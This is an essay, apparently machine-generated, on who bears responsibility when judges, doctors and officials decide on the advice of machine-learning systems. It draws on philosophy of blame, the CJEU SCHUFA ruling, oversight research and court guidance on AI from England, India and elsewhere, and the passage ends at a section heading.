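# Responsibility for decisions made on the advice of a machine-learning system

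## What it means to be responsible for a decision made with AI advice

Courts, hospitals, banks, police forces and public agencies use machine learning to advise the people who make their decisions. Machine-learning software finds patterns in past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer. It might give a judge an estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, a doctor a suggested diagnosis, or a loan officer a credit score. An *advisory system* is machine-learning software that gives a score, prediction or recommendation to a person with the formal power to decide. The *advised person* is the one who receives this advice, and may be a judge, a doctor, an official or a private individual. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the system to use and sets the rules under which the advised person works. The *developer* is the company or other body that builds the system.

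When such a decision goes wrong, most of these organisations rely on a short argument about who must answer for it: the system only advises and a human decides, so the human is responsible. The German credit agency SCHUFA gave a version of this argument to a woman whom a lender had turned down, telling her that it merely sent information to its business partners, who made the actual decisions. Her complaint led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union. In education, *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) describes the software's output as guidance and leaves the final decision with the student. In operational research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs argue in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (2024) that people must take responsibility for a decision whatever help an algorithm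 gave them, though they add that decision-makers carry it "in theory".

Whether the argument works depends on how much "only advises" covers, and on what "responsible" means.

### Advising and deciding

Software gives advice in several forms, and some leave the advised person more to do than others. A score is a number or a band, such as "high risk", and somebody still has to decide how much risk is too much. SCHUFA, for example, scores a person by placing her in a group with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as the group did. A ranking puts people or cases in order but doesn't set a cutoff. A recommendation names an action, so it already includes a view about how much risk is too much. Drafted text, such as a letter of refusal that an official edits and signs, supplies the reasons as well.

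The formal line between advising and deciding is easy to draw. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding commentary on the EU's AI Act, sort outputs into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A recommendation, such as a candidate to hire, can be a potential decision that people will evaluate. It becomes a decision if the organisation applies it automatically. On this account, a system decides when its output takes effect without any human intervention, so a single official at the end of the process is enough to make the system advisory.

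Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that the lender made the decision, and that the agency only supplied a score. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers with poor scores in almost all cases. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in this way. The judges were also concerned that consumers would be left without an explanation, because the bank generally lacks the information to explain the score, and the agency would not have to explain it if its work counted only as preparation. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, called the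 step from score to decision doubtful and noted that the court based it on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

So the same score might be advice at a bank whose staff often depart from it and a decision at a bank whose staff almost never do. The ruling interprets one article about data rights and does not settle who deserves blame for a wrongly refused loan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a moral lesson from it. The paper considers whether the person who adopted the recommendation exercised "a judgement or a reflex", and whether an *override*, a decision that departs from the system's advice, was available in fact. On its account, if someone adopts a recommendation without judgement, whoever answers for the recommendation answers for the decision too. That conclusion seems too hasty, because the person may be at fault for not using judgement.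 A loan officer who had an hour and the applicant's papers but never opened them is at fault for adopting the score by reflex, in a way that an officer who had no papers is not.

Workplaces also blur the line between advice and decision. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes clinical systems that suggested diagnoses while clinicians kept the final say, and jobs in which the system had the authority to decide and the worker had to explain its decision to customers. It also describes an intermediate arrangement in which the worker decides and the system's recommendation is formally advice, but the organisation expects her to start from it.

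### Four kinds of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many meanings the word "responsible" has. Karin Boxer reprints it in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, although he always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. The courts found him legally responsible for the deaths, and he is morally responsible for them as well. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) assume that adults are responsible in this last sense and adapt Hart's other four kinds of responsibility to AI.

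*Role responsibility* is a duty that comes with a post, so the captain had it before he left harbour. It makes the holder of the post the person who must answer for a decision.

*Causal responsibility* is the share of an outcome that a person's own contribution brought about. Porter and colleagues use a weaker definition, under which being one cause among several is enough. Under either definition, causal responsibility is a matter of fact, and even a storm can have it.

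A person is *morally responsible* for what she did if it is fair to blame or praise her for it. Porter and colleagues require that she was a cause of the outcome, could practically have chosen not to be one, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. For blame, they also require that she fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

*Liability* is a legal duty to compensate or be punished. It may or may not require fault.

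A deployer can create role responsibility with one sentence in a policy document, such as "the caseworker remains responsible for the final decision." Porter and colleagues observe that this kind of responsibility has only criteria of appropriateness. The duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support the person has, and free of conflict with her other duties. A duty that fails these criteria is badly assigned, but it is still assigned. The other kinds of responsibility have conditions that must hold before a claim that someone is responsible is true or just. A policy cannot make it true that the caseworker's contribution changed the outcome, or that she could have foreseen the harm.

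A legislature can create liability by rule, even without fault, and the law can make an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. A deployer lacks this power and can only write contracts, which with rare exceptions bind only the parties to them, and internal rules. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the other side owed her a legal duty and broke it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. An internal rule, such as a line in a job description, can at most help to establish the duty.

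A person can have one kind of responsibility for a decision without having another. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losses of over $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on a warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, ask whether the resignations were justified, given how many false alarms such systems raise. The resignations were at least fitting as a matter of role, since these people ran the business, but holding those roles does not mean that any of them could have told the true warning from the false ones.

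Members of the public also seem to distinguish between kinds of responsibility, though not as philosophers would. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) reports experiments in which people judged bail decisions involving humans and AI systems. Participants assigned tasks, authority and obligations mainly to the humans, but they assigned causal responsibility, blame and liability to humans and AI to a similar degree. This suggests that people do not assign blame solely according to who holds the post. The findings are evidence about opinion only, and Porter and colleagues would reject part of that opinion, because they hold that software cannot choose to act otherwise and so cannot be to blame.

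### One judge, three versions

Take an invented case. A man has pleaded guilty to burglary, and the judge may send him to prison or put him on probation. The court uses a *risk assessment tool*, an instrument that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or to miss a court date. The tool rates him "high risk". The judge refuses probation. Some months later a clerk discovers that the tool had drawn on the criminal record of another man with the same name, and that with the right record the score would have been low. (Without some such discovery the mistake might never come to light, because nobody can observe how a man in prison would have behaved on probation.)

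In version A, the judge studies the file, which contains the correct record, and writes down that she leans towards probation before she sees the score. Then she reads "high risk", assumes the tool has detected something she missed, and changes her mind without going back to the file.

In version B she has two minutes for the case and little in front of her besides the score.

In version C she has the file and the time, and she suspects that the score is wrong, but she follows it. Her superior tracks departures from the tool and requires her to justify each one, while she never has to justify agreeing with it.

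In each version she holds the same office, has the same legal power to grant probation and signs the same order, and the man goes to the same prison. She also has the same role responsibility, which means that she, not the software, must answer to him for the order. Her signature is a cause of his imprisonment every time, although in version B it is hard to find anything she added to the score.

The versions differ in whether it would be fair to blame the judge. In version A she had what she needed to catch the error and nothing to fear from catching it, so the mistake is hers, at least in large part. In version B she could not have caught it. She is more to blame if she could have adjourned the hearing and asked for the file but chose not to. If the court's timetable ruled that out, there is little to blame her for. Blame is harder to assign in version C. She understood enough to be uneasy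 and had the power to act, so she bears some blame. But whoever set up the tracking made the right decision risky for her and the wrong one safe, and it would be odd to ignore that person's responsibility.

Only in version A could the advised person both judge independently and disagree without penalty. *Independent judgement* is the ability to reach a reasoned view of the case on grounds other than the system's output, and to use that view to test the output. Both conditions concern what she was able to do, so a judge who had these abilities but did not use them still meets the conditions. They rest on an old philosophical idea that fair blame requires understanding and control. When both conditions hold, we can soundly infer from "a human decided" that the human is responsible, both morally and by virtue of her role. When either fails, she still has the responsibility that comes with her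 role, but her moral responsibility is in doubt.

Version B is plausible. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes users who may have to base their decisions solely on a system's recommendations, with no way to evaluate those recommendations independently.

English criminal law has a test similar to the two conditions. The Court of Appeal's *Field 2026 EWCA Crim 413 press summary* (2026) restates a rule that the House of Lords set out in 2007, under which another person's act that comes between a defendant's misconduct and the harm breaks the chain of causation only if it is "free, deliberate and informed". The dispute in *Field* was over whether a man's decision to drink whisky had been informed. In the courtroom example, the judge's decision comes between the harm and the earlier acts of the deployer and the developer. Her refusal was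 hardly informed in version B and not entirely free in version C. The parallel is loose, since courts use the rule to decide criminal charges and nobody in the example has committed a crime by building or buying a scoring tool.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that people in a post notice the difference. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. The screen always listed six possible actions, but the software let participants select six, four, two or only one of them, depending on their group. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than the rest, while the researchers found no significant difference between those with two, four and six. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in under 2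 per cent of decisions, probably because this could not resolve the situation. Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice, and the judge's power to grant probation in version B looks much like one. The experiment used novices and no real drone, and it measured only how responsible people felt, though people can feel innocent when they are not. Deployers could also cite it in their defence, because the group with one selectable action made the most accurate choices in the earlier rounds.

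### Why institutions favour the assumption

Institutions have respectable reasons for insisting that a human decide. One is legitimacy. The law gives judges the power to imprison, and EU data protection law, as the CJEU reads it, in principle prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Another reason is that people want someone to appeal to, and a named official can hear an objection and change the result. Even where the exceptions for contracts and consent apply, the organisation must let the person affected obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

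The assumption also protects the deployer and often the developer. Porter and colleagues describe the person nearest to the harm as a "liability sink", because she is often the easiest to sue. In their medical example, a clinician who acts on an incorrect recommendation risks bearing all of the liability even though the system was at fault. Focusing on her draws attention away from the people who designed, bought and approved the tool.

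The assumption also doesn't always make the advised person responsible. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which deals with chatbots, points out that a user can claim both that she only used a tool and that the decision was hers, and that an institution can blame the AI when it suits. In the burglary case, the judge could blame the tool and the court administration could blame the judge. The court administration's defence works equally well in all three versions of the case, because the judge signs the order in each. The man's right to bring his case before a human being does little for him unless that person can examine the score and reject it.

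## Why blame requires control and understanding

Most philosophers accept that a person is to blame for an action only if she meets two conditions. The *control condition* concerns whether she acted freely, and the *knowledge condition*, or epistemic condition, concerns whether she was aware of what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents each as necessary for praise or blame and the two together as sufficient. Roughly, a judge who cannot judge independently lacks the knowledge. A judge who would be penalized for disagreeing can still have control in the philosophers' sense.

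The usual view treats control and knowledge as separate conditions, though the encyclopedia's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* list philosophers who treat knowledge as a part of control. People's sense of control does seem to be related to how knowledgeable they feel. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than the others and saw a weaker causal link to the crash.

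### Control

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published an example suggesting that the control needed for responsibility doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. In the example, Jones is considering whether to do something. Black wants him to do it and can interfere with Jones's thinking if he wavers. Jones does it for his own reasons, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* also gives the main objection, which is that Black needs to know in advance what Jones will do. If earlier causes determine his choice, some philosophers will deny that Jones is responsible, and if they don't, he may have had an alternative.

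John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza took Frankfurt's side in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), and their account is the most influential of its kind. They argue that responsibility requires "guidance control" rather than the ability to do otherwise. A person has guidance control when the mechanism, or process, that leads to her action is her own and responds to reasons. Ordinary deliberation is one such mechanism. Someone under hypnosis lacks guidance control because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. The mechanism need not respond perfectly, but its responses must follow an understandable pattern. A person who accepts one reason as sufficient must also accept a stronger one, and moral reasons must be among those she recognizes.

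We can apply the test to the burglary case by supposing that an accident had left the man unable to walk but his score was still "high risk". In version B, where the judge has two minutes and little besides the score, she would still have refused probation because she would not have known about the accident. Her decision process responds to almost nothing but the score, so she is short of control as well as knowledge.

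Version A, where the judge has the file but drops her own view when she sees the score, is harder to classify. Her process is as unresponsive as in version B if we describe it as "following the score", but not if we describe it as "deciding after reading the file". Fischer and Ravizza's critics have objected to this focus on mechanisms, and some ask instead what the person was able to respond to. That seems the better question here. She was able to respond to the file, and independent judgement is an ability of this kind.

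Frankfurt's example also complicates the role of the freedom to disagree. A judge might study the file, conclude that the man is dangerous and refuse probation, without knowing that her superior, who is in Black's position, would have punished her for granting it. She is fully responsible for her decision because the penalty played no part in it. In version C, she follows the score because of the penalty. She still has guidance control, since acting from fear of a superior is a response to a reason, and a strong enough fact in the file might have outweighed that fear.

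Fairness, rather than a lack of control, better explains why the penalty reduces the judge's blame. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguishes between attributing an action to someone, as an expression of her values, and holding her to account for it, which involves making a demand of her and responding adversely if she fails to meet it. Holding someone to account raises questions of fairness, and Watson allows that we should perhaps moderate blame when a person's circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult to respect the standard. A judge with a watchful superior is in a far better position than the people Watson had in mind, but the same reasoning applies to her in a weaker form. It also makes the excuse a matter of degree, since having to fill in an extra form hardly excuses sending a man to prison, while the threat of dismissal excuses it more.

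Frankfurt's example does little to help a deployer, because written records look the same whether people agreed out of conviction or fear. An organisation that punishes disagreement will struggle to show why people agreed.

### Knowledge

In a hypothetical case from the encyclopedia's entry on the epistemic condition, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be to blame, John plausibly has to be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the alternatives. If he thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, unless the mistake was his own fault.

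Awareness here means something less than knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that many writers treat ignorance as the lack of a true belief, whether or not that belief would be well supported. Some philosophers say the belief must be in the person's mind at the time. Others think a background belief is enough, because otherwise a babysitter who forgot about a child's allergy would be excused just for forgetting. For consequences, the usual standard is whether the person could reasonably have foreseen them.

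In version B, the judge is aware that she is refusing probation. She isn't aware that she is imprisoning a man because of someone else's criminal convictions, which is what makes the refusal wrong. The output "high risk" looks the same whether the tool used the right record or the wrong one. To become aware of the error, she needs evidence other than the output, which is why the knowledge condition leads to independent judgement.

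Awareness of alternatives is the most disputed of the four. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that we can blame people only if they believed they had alternatives and understood what those alternatives meant. But Carolina Sartorio argues that someone who knows she has no alternative can still be to blame, as long as this knowledge doesn't affect her deliberation. On Levy's view, an official who wrongly believes that the rules require her to follow the score has an excuse, at least if the mistake isn't her fault.

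### Four requirements for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) apply these conditions to people who supervise AI systems and have the authority to influence them. They take the main purpose of such supervision to be reducing risk, and they identify four requirements a person must meet to do that.

| Requirement | What it means | Which condition it supports |
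|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Freedom to disagree |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation in which she decides | Independent judgement |
| Self-control | She can decide for any available course of action and follow through | Both |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to do the job properly | Neither |

Self-control is part of both control and understanding because it covers attention as well as action. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. She has a working stop button and the training to use it, but she can't stay attentive enough to judge when to press it.

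On one account, supervisors are morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but to be effective they also need fitting intentions. The account's example of bad intentions is a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He is entirely to blame for what he does, but he is useless as a safeguard. A court could therefore give its judges the control and understanding that blame requires and still get bad decisions from them.

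A penalty for disagreement is hard to fit into this scheme. Sterz and colleagues consider a worker who must file a report whenever she overrides the system. She lets an output stand because she thinks she would have no good explanation for overriding it. They treat this as a problem with her intentions. By their formula she remains morally responsible, and so does the judge in version C. That is defensible if "responsible" only means open to praise or blame, since how much blame would be fair is then a separate question. But it places the fault in her motives, even though somebody else designed the reporting rule. Freedom to disagree without penalty is therefore a stronger condition than causal power and self-control combined.

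They also describe how a deployer can give an advised person conflicting duties. In their example, a manager has to invite the best candidates to interview and also correct the software's unfairness, but can correct it only by inviting people who look less suitable on paper. Many advised persons are in this position because they use the system's advice and are also meant to be the safeguard against it.

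*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about the design of oversight work, connects the four requirements to what makes a job satisfying. It plausibly links self-control to stimulating tasks and autonomy. Its link between causal power and whether the supervisor sees her contribution as meaningful is less plausible, because the judge in version B might well believe that her work matters even though the score would still determine the outcome of every case.

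### Does the advised person need the system's reasons?

So far, epistemic access has meant knowing enough about the case. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that an advised person often also needs to know why the system gave its advice. They want someone to be open to blame when an AI-supported decision wrongs a person, and they think the human who makes the decision is often the best candidate. But they hold that she can fill that role only if she is in a position to know the morally relevant features of what she is doing.

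In one example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a hiring system accredited by a body he has good reason to trust. The system is biased against Black women, and it recommends rejecting April, a Black applicant. Herbert follows the recommendation. He knows he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. An explanation could change that, because if Herbert learned that the system had relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the college was historically Black and become suspicious.

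In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the ten leading applications himself and places April in his top three. She has relevant work experience and excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language, and has worked abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to choose her. The system leaves her out of its top three. It may be biased, or it may have found a pattern that Herbert missed, for instance that applicants with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so his decision is arbitrary either way.

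Baum and colleagues argue that a system's advice adds nothing when the human decision-maker agrees with it or already has conclusive reasons for her decision. When she disagrees and her reasons are not conclusive, the advice could improve her decision, but without an explanation she cannot tell what she is doing. They conclude that she can be directly responsible in those cases only if she has a suitable explanation.

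They favour explanations that give the system's reasons, meaning which pieces of information counted for or against the recommendation, how much each counted, and which cancelled out others. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns only that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. He still doesn't know whether the bribe counted against April or merely cancelled the value of her degree. He might accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

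This is a serious challenge to the claim that independent judgement is enough, because Herbert has reached a reasoned view of his own and is still stuck. He lacks the second part of independent judgement, the ability to use his view to test the output. The judge in version A is in a similar position. Rereading the file would have confirmed her view without explaining the disagreement. To catch the error, she needed to find out what the tool had counted, and a list of the convictions behind the score would have shown her the mistake at once. If nobody could give her such a list, she is less to blame than she first appeared.

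Yet she would have needed to know only the tool's inputs, not its full reasoning. And a person who can't explain a disagreement with the tool doesn't always have to decide arbitrarily. Baum and colleagues concede that the tool's good track record can sometimes settle the disagreement, but note that the human's record may be just as good, and that success is hard to measure in tasks like finding the best applicant. A rule about the burden of proof can also settle it. If a court requires positive grounds for prison, a judge who can't resolve a disagreement with the tool has a reason to grant probation.

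A reason explanation should give the information that actually contributed to the output, but in many systems nobody can identify that information directly. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original in similar cases and explaining that one instead, as the existing method LIME does. If the simpler model differs from the original in the case at hand, Herbert will settle his disagreement by weighing reasons that had nothing to do with the recommendation. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, a later talk by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, defends the underlying idea that people can properly explain an AI system's outputs by its practical reasons.

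### Human experts whom nobody can check

People have long relied on advice they couldn't verify. A judge can't check how a pathologist read a tissue sample, but we still consider her responsible for her verdict. By the same reasoning, she might be equally responsible when she relies on a model.

If the pathologist is wrong but the judge had good reason to rely on her, few people would blame the judge for the misreading. They would blame the pathologist instead. The judge is responsible only for whether the pathologist was a suitable expert, whether he asked her the obvious questions, and whether her testimony fitted the other evidence. The comparison therefore shows at most that reliance is sometimes reasonable, depending on what supports it, and not that an advised person is to blame for errors she couldn't detect.

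Just as a human expert has credentials, an advisory system can have accreditation and a measured record. A tool that has scored thousands of defendants may have a better documented record than any psychologist. But that record is an average, and Baum and colleagues point out in their hiring paper that even a thoroughly tested system can go wrong when the features of a case combine in an unusual way.

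The judge can also question a human expert. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a manager and a subordinate who share a professional background, so the manager can ask "do you see why this matters" and correct a misunderstanding by talking it through. They argue that none of this is reliably available with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks instead of just answering, and that there is no guarantee that conversation will change how such a system is disposed to behave. They are writing about delegation rather than advice, but the point about conversation applies to advice too. A risk score can't answer questions, and although a chatbot can answer fluently, its answer may not reflect what produced its advice.

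Finally, the expert answers for her own work. A pathologist who misreads a sample may lose her licence or have to pay damages, which gives her a reason to be careful and gives the injured person someone to blame. A model has no licence or money to lose. Its developer might answer for its advice instead, and Bellenguez and colleagues quote specialists in decision support who accept that they are "responsible for many (avoidable) consequences" of their clients' decisions. But these specialists write general rules long before a particular case arises. Someone who designs software for delivery routes will usually look for the shortest distance or time, and will rarely consider where a particular driver wants to stop for lunch. The decision-maker is the one who knows about such exceptions. Bellenguez and colleagues warn that when specialists and decision-makers divide responsibility, each may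 assume that a problem belongs to the other.

A judge who reasonably relies on a well-tested tool may be as blameless as one who reasonably relies on a pathologist. With the tool, however, it may be unclear who else is to blame, because nobody at the developer examined the defendant, whereas the pathologist examined the sample.

### Choosing to defer

Another objection is that an advised person who defers has chosen to defer, and so must answer for the result. Sometimes that is right. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following the blame for an ignorant act back to an earlier choice that caused the ignorance. Suppose John's employer gave him a booklet about the equipment and he threw it away unread. Holly Smith calls a choice like this a "benighting act". If John is to blame for throwing away the booklet, he may also be to blame for Mary's arm, even though he thought he was turning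 on a light. Tracing also explains why the judge in version B is more to blame if she could have adjourned.

The earlier choice must also meet the control and knowledge conditions, which creates a problem for tracing. If John was unaware that he ought to read the booklet, we have to trace that ignorance to a still earlier choice, and so on. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen conclude that the chain must end with someone who did what she believed at the time to be wrong, all things considered. By that standard, hardly any judge would be to blame for deferring, because few would ever have thought that what they were doing was wrong, all things considered.

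Other philosophers reject such a strict standard. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person can be to blame if she knew her action might well be wrong and went ahead anyway. William FitzPatrick argues that laziness, overconfidence or a lack of curiosity can make ignorance culpable, even if the person doesn't see these as faults. Levy replies that someone who doesn't see them as faults has no reason, from her own point of view, to change, so we can't reasonably expect her to. Guerrero's standard seems the most suitable for professionals. A judge who knows the tool makes mistakes, has time to look for them and decides to follow it in every case has accepted a risk on someone else's behalf.

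Many people who defer never make such a decision. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between *opting*, or confronting a major choice as one's own, and *drifting*, or being carried into it by inertia or procedure. Ji is concerned with people choosing careers and directions in life, but officials can drift too. A caseworker might follow the first fifty scores because they look right, then keep following them out of habit. There may be no single moment we could trace her blame to. If FitzPatrick is right, her lack of curiosity could be enough to make her blameworthy, provided that her workload left her room to be curious.

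People who use a machine-learning system often have too little time to check its advice, and the choice that put them in that position was the deployer's. If court officials allow a judge two minutes for each case and withhold the file, they take away the judge's means of catching the tool's errors. The officials might reply that they couldn't have foreseen a mix-up between two men with the same name. Whether this excuses them depends on how specific foresight must be. Some philosophers think a person must have foreseen the exact kind of harm that occurred, while others think it is enough to foresee harm of a more general sort. The more general standard looks right for this case. The officials couldn't have predicted this particular error, but they could easily have predicted that the tool would make errors and that a judge with two minutes wouldn't catch them.

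Baum and colleagues, in the hiring paper, are more doubtful about blaming deployers. The people who chose a system may have bought the best one available and had no way to foresee its bad outputs. That is a good defence of the purchase, but not of the timetable, which they could have changed without touching the software. Sterz and colleagues hold that everyone who had causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to a risk is responsible for it. On that account, a judge who could have adjourned shares the blame with the officials who made adjourning difficult.

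### Refusing to sign

The judge could have refused to sign the order, or resigned. Unlike the pseudo-choice in the drone experiment, resigning is a real option, and Sterz and colleagues count an option as real even if it is unattractive. If being able to refuse were enough for blame, however, a bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint would also be to blame. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Moritz Schlick treated a man forced to act at gunpoint as a plain example of a person who isn't free.

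A judge who knew that an order was unjust might have a duty to refuse it even if she would lose her post, since that is much less serious than losing her life. But in version B she does not know, so she has no more reason to refuse this order than the one before it. She could only refuse all of them, as a protest against the conditions in which she works.

It also matters what her refusal would achieve. If she resigns and a colleague takes over her list with the same two minutes and the same score, the man still goes to prison. She had a real option to leave, but she had very little causal power over his sentence. Refusing to sign gives her more power if it forces the court to adjourn and look at the file, and less if the court passes the order to someone else. A judge who stays for years, knowing that she can't check what she signs, may deserve blame for staying and for keeping quiet about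 it, but she isn't thereby to blame for the mistake about this man's record, which she had no means of finding.

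## How law and professional rules hold the advised person responsible

A judge who signs an order is legally responsible for it, and so is a lawyer who signs a court filing, even if someone else wrote every word. Most rules on AI advice extend this principle by making a named person responsible for whatever the software contributed. Other rules, mainly in data protection and the regulation of medical software, make legal consequences depend on whether a person had a real part in the decision. Naming a person is easier than ensuring she has a real part, because a rule-maker can do it without giving her the information or time she needs to review the case.

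### Judges

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025) makes judges in England and Wales personally responsible for material produced in their name. They must always read the underlying documents, check any information from an AI tool before relying on it, and have a basic understanding of what the tool can do. The guidance also covers clerks and judicial assistants, and judges whose staff use AI should discuss that use with them.

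In October 2026 the senior judiciary issued a position statement, which supplements the 2025 guidance, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). The main rule, as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), is that the judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable". AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case.

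Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, was the first British judge known to have used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment, in 2023. He took full personal responsibility for the text. He explained that the tool had done a task he was about to do himself, and that he "knew the answer and could recognise an answer as being acceptable". That is a good reason to hold him responsible, because it means he could judge the text independently. The guidance relies on the same idea when it suggests using AI to find material that a judge would recognise as correct, and advises against using it for legal analysis or for research the judge can't verify.

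These limits suit text better than scores. A judge can compare a summary with the document it summarises, but she has nothing to compare with a 60 per cent chance of reoffending, so she can't recognise it as correct. The guidance deals mainly with chatbots and does not discuss risk scores.

It also has no rule on how much time a judge should have, and none to protect a judge who rejects AI output. The lack of protection may not matter much in England, where full-time judges have security of tenure. The lack of a rule on time does matter, because a duty to read the underlying documents does not help the judge in version B of the burglary case, who has two minutes and no file.

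Outsiders will also struggle to find out whether a judge did her part. English judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment, so the losing side may never learn that she used an AI tool. In the Philippines, by contrast, a framework that the Supreme Court adopted in February 2026 requires court personnel to disclose which tools they used, for what purpose, and how far humans oversaw them, as Daily Tribune's *Supreme Court sets rules on AI use in Judiciary* (2026) reports. The framework also prohibits AI output as the sole basis of a decision and leaves full responsibility with the human decision-makers. But a judge could satisfy the "sole basis" rule by glancing at the charge sheet and then following a risk score, and the limit that the Wisconsin Supreme Court set for such scores in *State v. Loomis* is similarly weak.

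UNESCO published guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025) describes 15 principles and a set of recommendations for judicial organisations and individual judges. Rath (2025), a journalist, reports that, under one principle, judges should not delegate their mandate or rely exclusively on AI. The guidelines are not binding. UNESCO offers them as a benchmark for national standards. Addressing organisations too is sensible because few judges control their own caseload.

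### India's draft rules

India's proposed rules are far more detailed. In June 2026 a committee of judges published the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) as a preliminary draft, and later extended the deadline for comments to 15 July. The Chief Justice of India still called them draft regulations in a speech on 1 October, reported in ETV Bharat's *AI May Support Judicial Process, But Can Never Replace Judges* (2026). Each High Court's Chief Justice would choose the date from which a final version applies in that court.

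Regulation 8 places accountability for a decision made with the help of AI "exclusively" on the officer who made it. She can't escape accountability for a palpably wrong, illegal or harmful decision by citing the system's output, the fact that nobody can see how the system works, or a hallucination (a false statement that looks plausible).

Other parts of the draft make this fairer to an officer who had no way to detect the error. Judges and staff who have to use AI must receive regular training on its limits and typical errors. An officer who supervises a system keeps full discretion to accept, modify or reject what it produces. Courts may not use an unexplainable system where it could materially affect someone's rights or liberty. They also may not use AI for any risk scoring, whether to predict reoffending, assess flight risk or decide on bail. No authority can relax this ban, which would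 make the tool in the burglary case unlawful in an Indian court.

The ban on risk scoring seems a better answer than regulation 8 to the problem of scores that nobody can check, because it removes the score instead of holding the judge responsible for it. But courts also lose any scores that would have improved on a judge's unaided guess.

Three provisions fit less well with exclusive accountability. Contracts with private suppliers must protect the court from liability for harm caused by defects in their systems, which implies that someone other than the officer may be at fault. Officers must take reasonable care to verify AI output, but may skip verification if they record their reasons in writing. An officer with a hundred cases a day could write in each one that she had no time to check, and she would still be exclusively accountable for the results, though her notes would later show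 what had gone wrong. A court that refuses or restricts the use of an AI tool must also give written reasons, because the draft contains a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly. The draft doesn't set a minimum time for review or protect an officer who rejects the output, although it bans the use of AI for continuous monitoring of judges unless a law authorises it.

In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, an Indian trial court relied on precedents that an AI tool had made up. Mondaq's *Use Of Artificial Intelligence (AI) In Courts* reports that India's Supreme Court called this "misconduct" and not an error in decision-making. A finding of misconduct assigns blame as well as responsibility, which seems fair here because a judge can look up a precedent before relying on it.

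### Lawyers who cite invented cases

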